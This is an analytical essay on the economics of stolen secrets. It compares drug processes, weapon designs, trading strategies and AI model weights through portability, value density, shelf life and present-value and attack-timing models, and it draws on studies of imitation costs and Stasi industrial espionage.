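# Portability, value density and shelf life of stolen secrets in pharmaceuticals, defence, finance and AI

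## What makes a stolen secret usable, compact and lasting

A secret has economic or military value when it gives its holder an advantage over others. Companies and governments hold these secrets as formulas, drawings, computer code and data, and employees, hackers and spies steal them mostly by copying them. The value of a copy to the thief varies greatly between industries. Much of this variation is due to differences in how much a thief can do with the copy alone, how much value fits into what the thief carries away, and how long the advantage lasts.

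Suppose that one person copies four things in one night: the manufacturing file of an approved drug, the drawings of a fighter aircraft, a hedge fund's trading strategy, and the weights of an AI model, which are the learned numbers that let a computer run it. The next morning, the thief has a detailed recipe for a medicine they have no licence to sell and drawings of an aircraft they have no factory to build. They could use the trading strategy as soon as the market opens if they have capital, a broker and the right price data. They could also run the AI model that morning on rented chips, and it would perform about as well as it did for the company that paid to train it.

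### Three measures

Portability is the share of a secret's value that a thief can get from the copy without the owner's staff, plants, licences or data. If a strategy earns its fund $10 million a year, and a thief with some capital could earn $6 million a year from the stolen code, the strategy's portability is 60 per cent for that thief. Portability depends on who the thief is and what the secret is for. A rival drug company with its own plants and chemists can get far more out of a stolen process than a laboratory technician can. A government needs an aircraft industry to build a fighter from stolen drawings, but to shoot the fighter down it needs engineers who can find a weakness in the drawings and a missile that can exploit it.

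Value density is value per unit of what the thief must carry away, such as a byte, a page or a biological sample. AI weights are bulky compared with stolen documents. Developers of closed models seldom publish how large those models are, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released a very large open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes before overheads. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a post on a software blog, put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. A pocket-sized drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed would transfer it in about three and a half hours.

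Some invented prices illustrate value density. If a closed model of that size were worth $1 billion to a thief, each megabyte would be worth about $640. A 20-page description of a chemical process might take up 50 kilobytes and be worth $10 million, or $200 million per megabyte. The process is worth a hundredth as much as the model, but its value per megabyte is some 300,000 times higher, and a thief could photograph all 20 pages with a phone.

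Shelf life is how long a stolen secret still gives its holder an advantage. Since the advantage usually fades gradually, shelf life can be expressed as a half-life, the time in which a secret's yearly value to its holder falls by half. The half-life matters most in comparison with the time to use, the delay between the theft and the thief's first benefit from it. A secret with a half-life of one year and a time to use of three years loses seven eighths of its yearly value before the thief benefits from it. With a half-life of twenty years, it loses about a tenth over the same delay.

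How usable, compact and lasting a secret is can vary independently. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist Teece gives the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example of technology that is relatively easy to protect. The formula would fit on a page and has lasted for more than a century, but a thief without the brand and the bottlers could do little with it. An AI model's weights are bulky and immediately usable but, by most accounts, soon outdone. A trading strategy can be as compact as the syrup formula and as short-lived as the weights. The drawings of a fighter fill many files and take an industry to use, but they stay relevant for decades. The Pentagon plans to keep buying F-35s until the mid-2040s, according to *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

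People call a secret "portable" when it is easy to carry out of the building or easy to use, but some secrets are only one of these. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the techniques and know-how that improve how developers build or run AI models. Experts at their workshop said some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Turning one into a working model still takes computing power, data and engineering talent. A model's weights are much harder to carry out but much easier to use, because whoever has the file can run and adapt the model without doing any research. Portability, as defined here, covers only use. Ease of carrying belongs with value density, although it also depends on the guards and network monitors around the secret.

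### What the copy leaves out

Most secrets make money only when combined with what economists call complementary assets, such as factories, approvals, capital, chips or skilled staff. Teece's example is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British firm EMI invented the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its lead in the market, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants. EMI fully understood its own machine but lacked large-scale manufacturing and a sales network for medical equipment. A thief with only EMI's files would presumably have done even worse, but an established equipment maker could have made a great deal of money from them.

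Some complementary assets are easier to obtain than others. Teece distinguishes generic assets, which serve many purposes, from specialised ones, on which a particular innovation depends. Most equipment for making running shoes, for example, is generic. A thief can run a stolen AI model on rented chips, since they run one company's model as readily as another's, but nobody rents out production lines by the hour that are approved to make another company's drug.

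Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but have not written down, so a stolen file lacks it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of their centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the remedy was to wear fabric gloves, because traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a machine that turns at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute.

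The gloves show how small the missing piece can be, but they are weaker evidence that missing pieces stop anyone. The engineers found the answer by trial and error after losing, by Carrigan's estimate, a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. One such gap is a nuisance, but a complicated weapon or biological process may have hundreds, and the delays add up. Even so, a thief who has to work through them may finish sooner than someone who began with nothing, and the time saved is the thief's head start.

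### How a stolen secret loses value

Someone who steals a secret by copying a file leaves the owner with the original, often with no sign of the theft. The owner loses exclusivity, the position of being the only one who knows. The damage depends on how the thief uses the copy, and there may be none if the thief never uses it. A thief who trades on a pattern stolen from a fund competes with it for the same profit, so the fund's earnings fall as soon as the thief starts trading. A second copy of an AI model's weights does not slow the first, and the damage comes when the thief undercuts the developer's prices or uses the model for something the developer would have refused.

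Apart from any loss of exclusivity, the advantage a secret gives shrinks over time. One cause is supersession, in which the secret loses relative value because something better has become available. The secret works as well as before, but fewer people would pay for it. Another cause is independent discovery, in which a third party arrives at the same thing honestly and perhaps publishes it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat both as parts of shelf life. They expect shelf life to vary widely even within AI, with some innovations giving an advantage for weeks and others possibly for years.

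The owner can also reduce a stolen secret's value by responding to the theft. Once a fund knows that a former employee has its code, it can change the strategy or go to court. An air force can alter the radar or tactics that the stolen drawings revealed. The owner has to discover the theft first, so a thief who uses a secret quietly may benefit from it for longer. Some responses are also easier than others. Software can be updated, but the shape of an aircraft already in service is nearly permanent, and an AI developer cannot alter a copy of its model's weights on someone else's disk.

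Finally, a secret can lose its value to both owner and thief because the market it served closes. If doctors stop prescribing a drug, the process for making it is no longer useful. If an exchange changes its rules, a trading strategy that depended on the old ones no longer works. This differs from supersession because nothing better needs to have replaced the secret.

### The four kinds of secret

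A drug company's secrets about each product include the results of patient trials and the process for making the drug in quantity. US law prescribes much of what the manufacturing file contains. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Master production and control records*, a company must record the weight or measure of every component, the range of yields beyond which it has to investigate, and complete instructions for making and testing the product. A competent manufacturer could presumably follow such a file, but the file alone would not get a thief permission to sell the drug. Under the *Guideline for Submitting Supporting Documentation in Drug Applications* (1987) from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, applicants should describe each production step, the operating conditions and the equipment, and give the name and location of every facility involved, down to the building number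 where appropriate. A stolen file would not include these details for the thief's own facilities. For medicines that companies grow in living cells, a thief may also want a vial of the cells, which no document can replace.

The military counterpart of the manufacturing file is the technical data package. DAU's *What is a Technical Data Package (TDP)?*, a page from the Pentagon's training university for weapons buyers, says the package contains drawings, models, specifications, quality rules, software documentation and documents on how the parts connect. The most complete version allows full production by the original designer or "any other capable manufacturer". The package is therefore not enough without the ability to manufacture. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reported that a study by Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, had found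 48 parts, including canopies, that its suppliers cannot make in sufficient numbers. In fiscal 2025 the American F-35 fleet could perform all its assigned missions only 25 per cent of the time, and GAO found that capacity shortages persist for key parts. So even the people with the best access to the drawings cannot get enough parts. Their problem is quantity, though, because they have more than 800 jets to supply. A rival state might still be able to build a few aircraft, or use one good subsystem in a fighter of its own.

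A trading strategy starts from a signal, a pattern in data that predicts prices well enough to trade on. Code uses the signal to set how much to buy, when to sell, and how to split up orders so that the fund's own buying does not push up the price. The code is often small, though the historical data behind it can be very large. A thief needs capital, market access and live data to use the strategy, and the fastest strategies also require computers close to the exchange. A competing firm already has all of these, while a lone employee may have none. The profit is limited in any case, because trading on a pattern moves prices in the direction that makes the pattern disappear.

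A thief can steal two kinds of secret from an AI developer, model weights and algorithmic insights. The weights are a finished product. A 2024 report on securing them by RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the result of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief gets the product of all that spending in one set of files. Running the weights takes powerful hardware. Moonshot AI's model card, for example, lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips as compatible. An algorithmic insight is a technique or know-how that improves how developers build or run models. It does nothing by itself, but as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, its holder can apply it to one generation of models after another, which in some respects makes it worth more than any single set of weights.

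People who compare these fields tend to say that stolen drug secrets are worth little without regulatory approval, that stolen weapon designs are worth little without an industry to build them, that stolen trading code loses its value within months, and that stolen AI weights can be used at once but are soon surpassed by better models. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli make a strong version of the argument about weapons. They argue that Imperial Germany could build a battleship to rival Britain's Dreadnought, whereas China, when they wrote, was struggling to bring its fighters up to the American standard, because technology had become so complex that imitation no longer saved time or money.

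All four claims need to be tested against the record, and each is open to doubt. The need for approval stops a thief from selling the drug, but a competitor can still read the trial data and drop a project that was going to fail. A thief may want the fighter aircraft's drawings to work out how to defeat it, rather than to build one. The figure of "months" for trading strategies can only be an average, since some may last for days and others for decades. A superseded AI model can still do everything it could on the day of the theft, so it remains useful to a thief who wanted a particular ability, such as breaking into computers, rather than the best model on the market.

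## Formal models of what a stolen secret is worth and when to use it

A stolen trading strategy can earn money within weeks but may be nearly worthless in a few years, while a stolen drug process may earn nothing for seven years and then produce income for decades. Economists compare such streams of income by their present value, the sum today that is worth as much as the whole stream. The model below uses invented inputs and is only meant to illustrate how half-life, time to use and complementary assets together affect a secret's value.

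### A present-value model

Let F be the secret's yearly value to the thief at the time of the theft. F already includes portability because it measures what the thief can earn from the copy, not what the owner earns.

The yearly value then decays from F to F·exp(−dt) after t years, where the decay rate d is ln 2 divided by the half-life in years. For example, d is 0.69 for a half-life of one year and 0.035 for a half-life of twenty.

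Money that arrives later is also worth less to the thief now. At a discount rate r of 10 per cent a year, $100 due in a year is worth about $90 today. The decay and discount factors multiply, so the income t years after the theft has a present value of F·exp(−(r + d)t) per year.

The thief earns nothing until the time to use, L, has passed. Adding up all the income from then on, and subtracting the cost K of the complementary assets the thief must obtain, gives the value of the secret:

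V = F · exp(−(r + d)L) / (r + d) − K

The table uses an F of 100 for every secret (for example, $100 million a year) and a discount rate of 10 per cent. The delays and half-lives are guesses, but measurements of trading signals and of successive AI models can improve two of them.

| Secret | Time to use (years) | Half-life (years) | Value before K | Loss from one more month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
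| Trading strategy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 58 | 12% |
| AI model weights | 0.1 | 1 | 116 | 6% |
| Drug process | 7 | 15 | 246 | 1% |
| Weapon design | 12 | 20 | 148 | 1% |

The drug process is worth the most, although it earns nothing for seven years. The weapon design lasts longer, and if a thief could use both immediately, the design would be worth 743 and the drug process 684. But the design takes five years longer to put to use, which more than cancels that advantage.

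Each month of delay removes the same percentage of the secret's remaining value, however long the thief has already waited. For the drug process, the loss is only about 1 per cent a month, but it compounds to 64 per cent over seven years. After the same delay, a trading strategy would be worth about $2,000 where F is $100 million.

The cost of complementary assets can change the ranking. Suppose they cost 5 for the trading strategy, 20 for the weights, 200 for the drug process and 500 for the weapon. The weights are then worth 96, the strategy 53, the drug process 46 and the weapon minus 352. The thief can choose not to build the weapon, so the drawings are worth nothing unless someone else will pay for them.

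K also depends on who the thief is. A drug company with an idle plant might need to spend only 50, and the stolen process would then be worth 196 to it, more than any of the other three. The delay depends on what the thief wants the secret for. If a state wanted the aircraft drawings to help it defeat the aircraft, and needed three years for that instead of twelve, the value before subtracting K would rise from 148 to 496, with F unchanged.

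The value of each secret also depends on how patient the thief is. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the weights are worth 102 before K, the drug process 72, the strategy 54 and the weapon design 26. An employee who fears arrest may discount the future at least that steeply, whereas a government planning its air force for the 2040s presumably does not. The two could therefore choose different secrets from the same four, even if all the complementary assets were free.

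### Whether value really decays this way

The formula assumes steady decay, which needs some evidence. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, estimated how fast the revenue that owners earn from their inventions falls. In several European countries, owners had to pay an annual fee to keep a patent in force. An owner who pays presumably expects at least that much revenue, so the rate at which owners let patents lapse indicates how fast revenue falls.

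Patent renewals in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland in the 1930s gave an estimated decay rate in value of about 25 per cent a year, with a likely range of 18 to 36 per cent. At 25 per cent, the half-life is a little under three years. A more flexible curve gave almost the same results as steady decay. Earlier economists had assumed rates of 10 per cent or less, by analogy with machines that wear out, but losing exclusivity and being replaced by newer inventions evidently reduce value faster than wear does.

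This estimate casts doubt on the table's 15-year half-life for the drug process, which implies a decay rate of under 5 per cent. At 25 per cent, the process's value before K would be 25 instead of 246. It is worth more than the AI weights only if its half-life is longer than about six and a half years. But Pakes and Schankerman measured an average over all kinds of patent, and a patent publishes the invention it protects. A secret process for a drug that doctors keep prescribing could hold its value much longer than the average patent.

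Some secrets lose their value suddenly instead of gradually, for instance when the owner discovers the theft and goes to court. If the risk of a sudden loss is constant, it has the same effect on average as faster decay, and the formula can include it in d. If the fund has an even chance of discovering and stopping the trading thief in every six months, the strategy's value before K falls from 58 to 26. But the risk is seldom constant, because using a secret makes a thief easier to detect, so waiting may sometimes be better.

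### When waiting pays

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev worked out when an attacker should use a perishable resource for breaking into a computer system. Their main example is the zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. An insider in the target's organisation can also be such a resource.

The model has two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it now. The attacker knows this year's stakes, meaning how much a successful attack would be worth, but knows only the odds of different stakes in future years. The best policy is to attack whenever the stakes reach a threshold, T.

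Write q for the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G for the average gain when they do, and w for the discount factor, which is 0.9 if a payoff next year counts for 90 per cent of one today. With probability q the attacker gains G and keeps a resource that survives with probability S. Otherwise the attacker gains nothing this year and keeps a resource that survives with probability P. The value of the resource is therefore

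V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

In the basic example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Using the resource halves its chance of survival, so S is half of P. With a threshold of 4 and a Persistence of 1.0, q is one half, G is 5, and the resource is worth 2.5 divided by 0.325, or 7.69. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the value for every threshold, and some of their results are below.

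| Persistence | Always use | Wait for 3 or more | Wait for 4 or more | Wait for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 2.68 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 3.77 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 5.88 | 6.52 | 6.37 | 3.88 |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.50 | 7.69 | 5.71 |

At a Persistence of 0.1, the attacker should strike at once however low the stakes, because the resource will probably be useless by next year anyway. The attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3 when Persistence is 0.9, and at least 4 when it is 1.0. Higher Stealth lowers this threshold. With Persistence at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 when Stealth is 0.1 to 1 when Stealth is also 0.8, because using the resource then doesn't reduce its chance of remaining usable.

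At a Persistence of 0.9, waiting for higher stakes gains the attacker only 11 per cent over always attacking. The gain is larger when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same formula gives a best threshold of 16 and a value of 24.6, against 17.6 for always attacking.

When the stakes are the same every year, the attacker should use the resource immediately and for as long as it works. Waiting would delay the gain without increasing it, and the resource might stop working in the meantime. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who exploit stolen credit card details.

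The paper also discusses four historical cases, one of which did not involve computers. In September 2010 China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, cut off these metals during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in production elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again. The model suggests that China should have saved the threat for a dispute with higher stakes. That reading is reasonable, but the paper gives no values for Stealth, Persistence or the stakes in any of the four cases, so they illustrate the ideas but do little to test the formula.

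Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, objected that nobody can measure the stakes and that the earlier model leaves out what an attacker loses if discovered. Their own model includes those losses. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act at once when the expected total is positive and otherwise never, because waiting cannot make a negative total positive. When the gains varied randomly over time, the best date in their simulations depended on the size of the swings. But they picked the best date in each run after seeing how the gains had turned out, which no real attacker can do.

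### From break-in tools to stolen secrets

Both models concern means of intrusion, whereas a stolen secret is usually the result of one. A software company can make an exploit useless with a patch, but most secrets lose value gradually. The closest equivalent of Persistence is the share of a secret's yearly value left after a year without use. With the illustrative half-lives, this is 0.25 for the trading strategy, 0.5 for the weights, 0.95 for the drug process and 0.97 for the weapon design. The equivalent of Stealth is the share left if the thief does use the secret, which depends on whether the owner would notice and how they could respond.

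AI weights have nearly the same Stealth as Persistence, because the developer cannot alter the thief's copy. The thief therefore has little reason to wait, unless the purpose is a one-off attack that would prompt its victims to improve their defences. A trading strategy loses most of its value within a year whether or not the thief uses it, and for most strategies the stakes are similar from one trading day to the next. The thief should therefore start at once, perhaps trading in small amounts to avoid the fund's notice.

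A drug process has high Persistence, and selling the drug could expose the thief, since regulators and rivals would see the product. But the market for an established drug is fairly steady, so the thief has no high-stakes year to wait for. The seven-year delay in the example comes from building plants and getting approval, not from a choice to wait. Paulson and Griffin's rule fits this case well, and it implies that a company should never use the process if it expects lawsuits to cost more than the process would earn, and should begin immediately if it is beyond the reach of the owner's courts.

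Stolen weapon designs can favour either waiting or immediate use, depending on the purpose. A flaw they reveal in an aircraft's radar may last for decades if nobody exploits it, but the air force will try to correct it after the first losses, and the knowledge is worth far more in a war than in peacetime. High Persistence, low Stealth and rare but enormous stakes all favour waiting. A state that wants to build an aircraft from the same drawings should start straight away, because the owner cannot take the designs back and construction may take twelve years.

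This makes it hard for the owner to judge the damage. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low. If nothing happens for years after weapon data is stolen, the thief may have been unable to use it or may be saving it. A few years without incident are much better evidence that the danger has passed when the stolen secret is a trading strategy.

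### Why a stolen secret is hard to sell

So far the thief has used the secret personally, but many thieves lack the means and would have to sell it. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) calls this a fundamental paradox. It would not arise if the seller kept enforceable rights over the information's use, as the holder of a good patent does, but a thief has no such rights.

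Arrow suggested that buyers might rely on the average past value of similar information. Suppose nine out of ten stolen trading strategies for sale are worthless and the tenth is worth 58. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay no more than 5.8 for any of them. Whoever has the good one would do better to trade on it or take it to a new employer, where its results would show its value. The seller could also easily lose exclusivity, because any buyer can copy the information at little or no cost and resell it.

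The paradox affects AI weights least, because a seller can run the model and let buyers query it without handing over the file. Buyers must still trust that the file contains the same model, and later buyers will pay less if the first buyer resells it. The seller of a trading strategy can show a record of its profits, but a few good months may be luck. Each additional buyer also reduces the others' profits.

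The seller of a stolen drug process can provide a sample of the drug, and a competent laboratory can test its purity. The sample does not show what the drug cost to make or how many batches failed, yet low cost and few failures may be all that makes the process valuable. A foreign government offered a stolen weapon design might check a few drawings against photographs or captured parts, but it would not learn whether the full set was complete and accurate until its engineers had worked with it, perhaps for years.

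All these difficulties are smaller when the buyer orders the theft. An intelligence service that tells an insider which files to take has already decided what they are worth to it, though the insider still risks not being paid.

### Who keeps the profit

A thief who finds a way to use a secret may still see most of the money go to someone else. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, proposed a theory of who profits from an innovation. In one of his examples, most of the profit from EMI's CAT scanner went to others. Two later entrants, Technicare and General Electric, could already provide the training and servicing that hospitals needed for such a sophisticated machine.

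Teece argues that when an innovation is easy to imitate, profit tends to go to whoever controls the specialised assets it needs. A company with a complete monopoly of such an asset could in principle take all the profit. A copy can therefore earn more for its new holder than the original earned for the owner, so portability can exceed 100 per cent. Arrow had made the related point that the original possessor of information may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others.

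Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, clarified when an innovator's need for other assets matters. If those assets are sold in competitive markets, the number needed doesn't matter, because the innovator can buy them at the going price. If they are scarce, their owners can bargain for a share of the profit, and an inventor who has only a good idea and a useless patent is in a poor position. A thief is in a worse position because the owners can also threaten to report the theft.

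This means that K depends partly on bargaining when the thief lacks the assets. Suppose the drug process would be worth 246 to a thief with free use of a suitable plant. If only one plant can make the drug and its owner knows that, the owner might demand nearly all of the 246. The secret would be as valuable as before, but the thief would get little of that value.

Teece's argument fits drugs well, since approved plants and sales networks are specialised and hard to obtain quickly. The largest producers also gain the most from a better process because, as Winter explains, a firm can apply a cheaper method across all its existing capacity. Saving $1 a dose is worth $50 million a year to a company that makes 50 million doses annually, but only $1 million to one that makes a million.

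A state that steals a weapon design usually also controls the factories, so it does not need to share the proceeds. A freelance hacker who steals the same drawings has very few possible customers and no other use for them. The theory applies least to trading strategies, because brokers, data and computing are mostly available at market prices, though capital is not. A lone employee with $50,000 can earn little from a strategy that would make millions for a fund, so they need an investor or an employer, who will want a large share.

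*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) applies Teece's theory to generative AI and lists six complementary assets: computing facilities, systems for delivering a model to its users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and feedback from a large number of users. AI weights are a mixed case because a thief can rent computing power, but the user feedback and the non-public data stay with the developer.

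Azoulay and colleagues also describe a leak that comes close to a natural experiment. In early 2023 Meta began to give approved researchers access to Llama, its language model. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Several improved versions appeared within a month. They report that by the end of the year, 30 per cent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups descended from Llama. The leak did not stop customers from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

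The 30 per cent probably overstates the leak's effect, because Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly that July. Llama was also not the best model of its time, so the episode is weak evidence of what a rival could earn from the leading one. It still fits Teece's theory, because many people could build on the weights while the established companies kept their customers. A thief who wants the model for private use, such as finding flaws in other people's software, needs no customers and could do without most of the six assets.

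## Surveys and statistical studies of what copying costs and what theft yields

Economists have roughly measured some of the delays, costs and half-lives that determine what a secret is worth to a thief. Most of their work concerns legal copying, which is a useful baseline because a thief gains only the advantage that theft gives over what a competent rival could do without it.

### The cost of copying without a theft

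Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first systematic measurements of the cost of copying in 1981. According to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from major American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what it would take to copy the other 14.

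Imitation cost covered everything the copier spent to bring its version to market: applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, factory equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the original had a patent, the figure included the cost of inventing around the patent. Imitation time ran from the start of the copier's applied research to the day its product went on sale.

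On average, copiers spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. Costs varied widely, though. For about half the products, the copier spent either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovator had spent, and for about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In many of those cases the innovator had know-how that was not disclosed in any patent and came from long experience with related products.

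All this copying was legal and done without stolen files. If a product cost its inventor $100 million, a typical legal copier would spend $65 million. Stolen files could spare a thief much of the research and specification, but not the plant and marketing, which are also part of the $65 million. If the plant and marketing came to $40 million, even a perfect set of files would save at most $25 million. The saving could be larger for the one product in seven that was protected by know-how, if somebody had written the know-how down.

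According to Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, the cost of copying varied widely between products, partly because some were drugs subject to FDA rules. Without patents, a copier could often have worked out a new drug's composition and begun making it quickly and cheaply. A stolen formula would therefore have saved a drug company little, but stolen test results might have saved it more, depending on how much testing the regulator made each applicant repeat.

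Patents raised the cost of copying by a median of about 30 per cent in drugs, 10 per cent in chemicals and 7 per cent in electronics and machinery. Rivals still copied about 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. If the chance of a first copy was the same every year, they would have copied half within about three years. That is close to the half-life of a little under three years that Pakes and Schankerman's patent renewal data imply, although the two figures measure different things. A thief who needs seven years to use a stolen product design will often enter the market after legal copiers.

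### What a willing teacher has to add

The cost of deliberately transferring technology shows how much a company's documents leave out. Teece (1977), in *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms*, studied 26 projects in which companies transferred manufacturing technology to willing recipients abroad. He separated the cost of passing on know-how, such as engineers' time and training, from the cost of the equipment. Passing on know-how accounted for 19 per cent of total project cost on average, ranging from 2 to 59 per cent. The average was 10 per cent in chemicals and petroleum refining and 36 per cent in machinery.

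A thief cannot ask the owner's engineers for help, so filling the same gap should cost the thief more. The industries also differ, because temperatures, pressures and quantities describe much of a chemical process, whereas making a machine depends more on tacit knowledge in the workshop. If the same holds for drugs and weapons, the process for making a chemically synthesised drug should be more portable than the design of a missile.

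Companies seem to consider it riskier to let out their processes than their products. Mansfield asked chemical firms how they expected to exploit their research abroad in the first five years. They planned to use foreign subsidiaries in 72 per cent of projects for entirely new products, but in only 17 per cent of those for entirely new processes. In the other 83 per cent, they preferred to keep the process at home and export what it made. They explained that it is much harder to tell whether a foreign firm is illegally imitating a process than a product. A stolen process may keep its value for a long time because the owner never finds out.

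### How long secrecy and lead time protect a firm

Information about new technology spreads quickly even when nobody steals it. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Mansfield (1985) asked 100 American firms how soon rivals learned about their new technology. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how a finished one worked within about a year. Processes leaked more slowly than products. A thief who wants only to know what a competitor is planning, or roughly how its product works, may therefore find out little more than a year early. Knowing how a product works still leaves a rival far from having the drawings, tolerances and test results needed to make it.

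How firms protect their innovations gives another indication of shelf life. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, a reprint of a 1987 paper, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (2013) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, who rated several methods of protection on a seven-point scale. For processes, the managers generally rated patents lowest, secrecy higher, and lead time and experience from early production higher still. For products, they rated patents above secrecy, since customers and rivals can buy a product and examine it, but usually rated lead time and good sales and service above both.

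In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) repeated the survey with 1,478 American industrial laboratories, which reported the share of their innovations that each method had protected effectively. For products, the averages were about 53 per cent for lead time, 51 per cent for secrecy and 35 per cent for patents. For processes, they were about 51 per cent for secrecy, 38 per cent for lead time and 23 per cent for patents. Secrecy had evidently become much more important for protecting products since the earlier survey.

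A firm that relies on lead time expects rivals to catch up and plans to have something better by then, so its secrets probably have a short shelf life. A firm that relies on keeping a process secret expects it to stay valuable for as long as no outsider sees inside the plant. These are inferences, because neither survey asked how many years a secret lasted.

The drug industry again stood out as the only one of the 18 most heavily sampled industries in which most of Levin and colleagues' respondents considered product patents strictly more effective than every other method of protection. A court can easily establish whether two molecules are identical, but not whether parts of two complicated machines do the same work in much the same way. A drug patent also discloses the molecule, so a thief has more to steal about how to make and test the drug than about what it is.

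Guided missiles were close to the opposite case. Patents gave them relatively little protection, yet copying them was very expensive, presumably because their complexity makes reverse engineering costly. Stolen drawings replace much of that reverse engineering, so they could save a missile maker more than a stolen formula saves a drug maker, but they would not replace experience on the production line. Scherer (2015) notes in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* that the cost of each aircraft falls as a company builds more of them, and that a firm imitating a new airliner may have to spend as much money and time as the original developer.

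Few firms can use such secrets. The typical respondent to Levin and colleagues' survey said that three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation and six to ten could duplicate an ordinary one. The owner of a stolen secret therefore has few suspects to consider.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

The best evidence of what a thief gains comes from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Its foreign intelligence arm kept an electronic record of the technical material it received. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) matched these records to industries in East and West Germany. Their working paper of the same title (2017) explains the method at length.

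Stasi evaluators logged each item's date, source and keywords, then passed the item to the state enterprises and laboratories that might use it. The enterprises also requested material. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered material on it between May and September 1988.

The database lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson assigned the most common keywords to industries and so placed 151,627 of the items in at least one of 16 sectors. Computers and electronics accounted for 100,279 items and chemicals for 33,409, with some items counted in several sectors. They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, or how much it produced from given amounts of labour and capital, on both sides of the border.

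Write g for the logarithm of the ratio of West to East German productivity in a sector. The main equation explains how g changes over the next three years:

Δg = ρS + ηP − θg + sector effect + year effect + error

S is the number of stolen items that arrived in the previous three years per million euros of East German output. P is the West's lead in patent applications per million euros of output, used as a proxy for each side's own research. The sector effects account for different long-run trends across industries, and the year effects account for events that affected every industry. If espionage helped the East catch up, ρ should be negative.

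In the 2017 paper, ρ was −0.049. If a sector received one standard deviation more information (about 1.4 items per million euros of output), its West-to-East productivity ratio was about 7 per cent lower after three years than it would otherwise have been.

The Stasi may have spied most in industries that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson made two further estimates. One used only the information they would expect from informants already active in 1970, whose placement could not have been affected by the Stasi's later priorities. The other used the loss of information when productive informants stopped reporting, for example because they retired or lost their jobs. Both estimates showed larger effects than the original, but the differences were not statistically significant. Stolen information also had no clear effect on the productivity of 18 other developed countries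 relative to West Germany, which is reassuring because those countries did not receive it.

The estimated total effect is less certain, as it more than doubled during revision. The June 2017 paper estimated that, without espionage, the West-to-East productivity ratio at the end of the Cold War would have been about 6 per cent higher. A later draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* put the figure at 9.5 per cent. The published version put the East-to-West ratio at 13.3 per cent lower without espionage, equivalent to a West-to-East ratio about 15 per cent higher. Every version shows a gain for East Germany, but it is modest beside a West German lead of nearly three to one.

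The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the financial returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. According to the last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence arm, its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. Comparing the returns with this budget makes espionage look more profitable than it was, because the budget leaves out what the factories spent to turn the documents into products.

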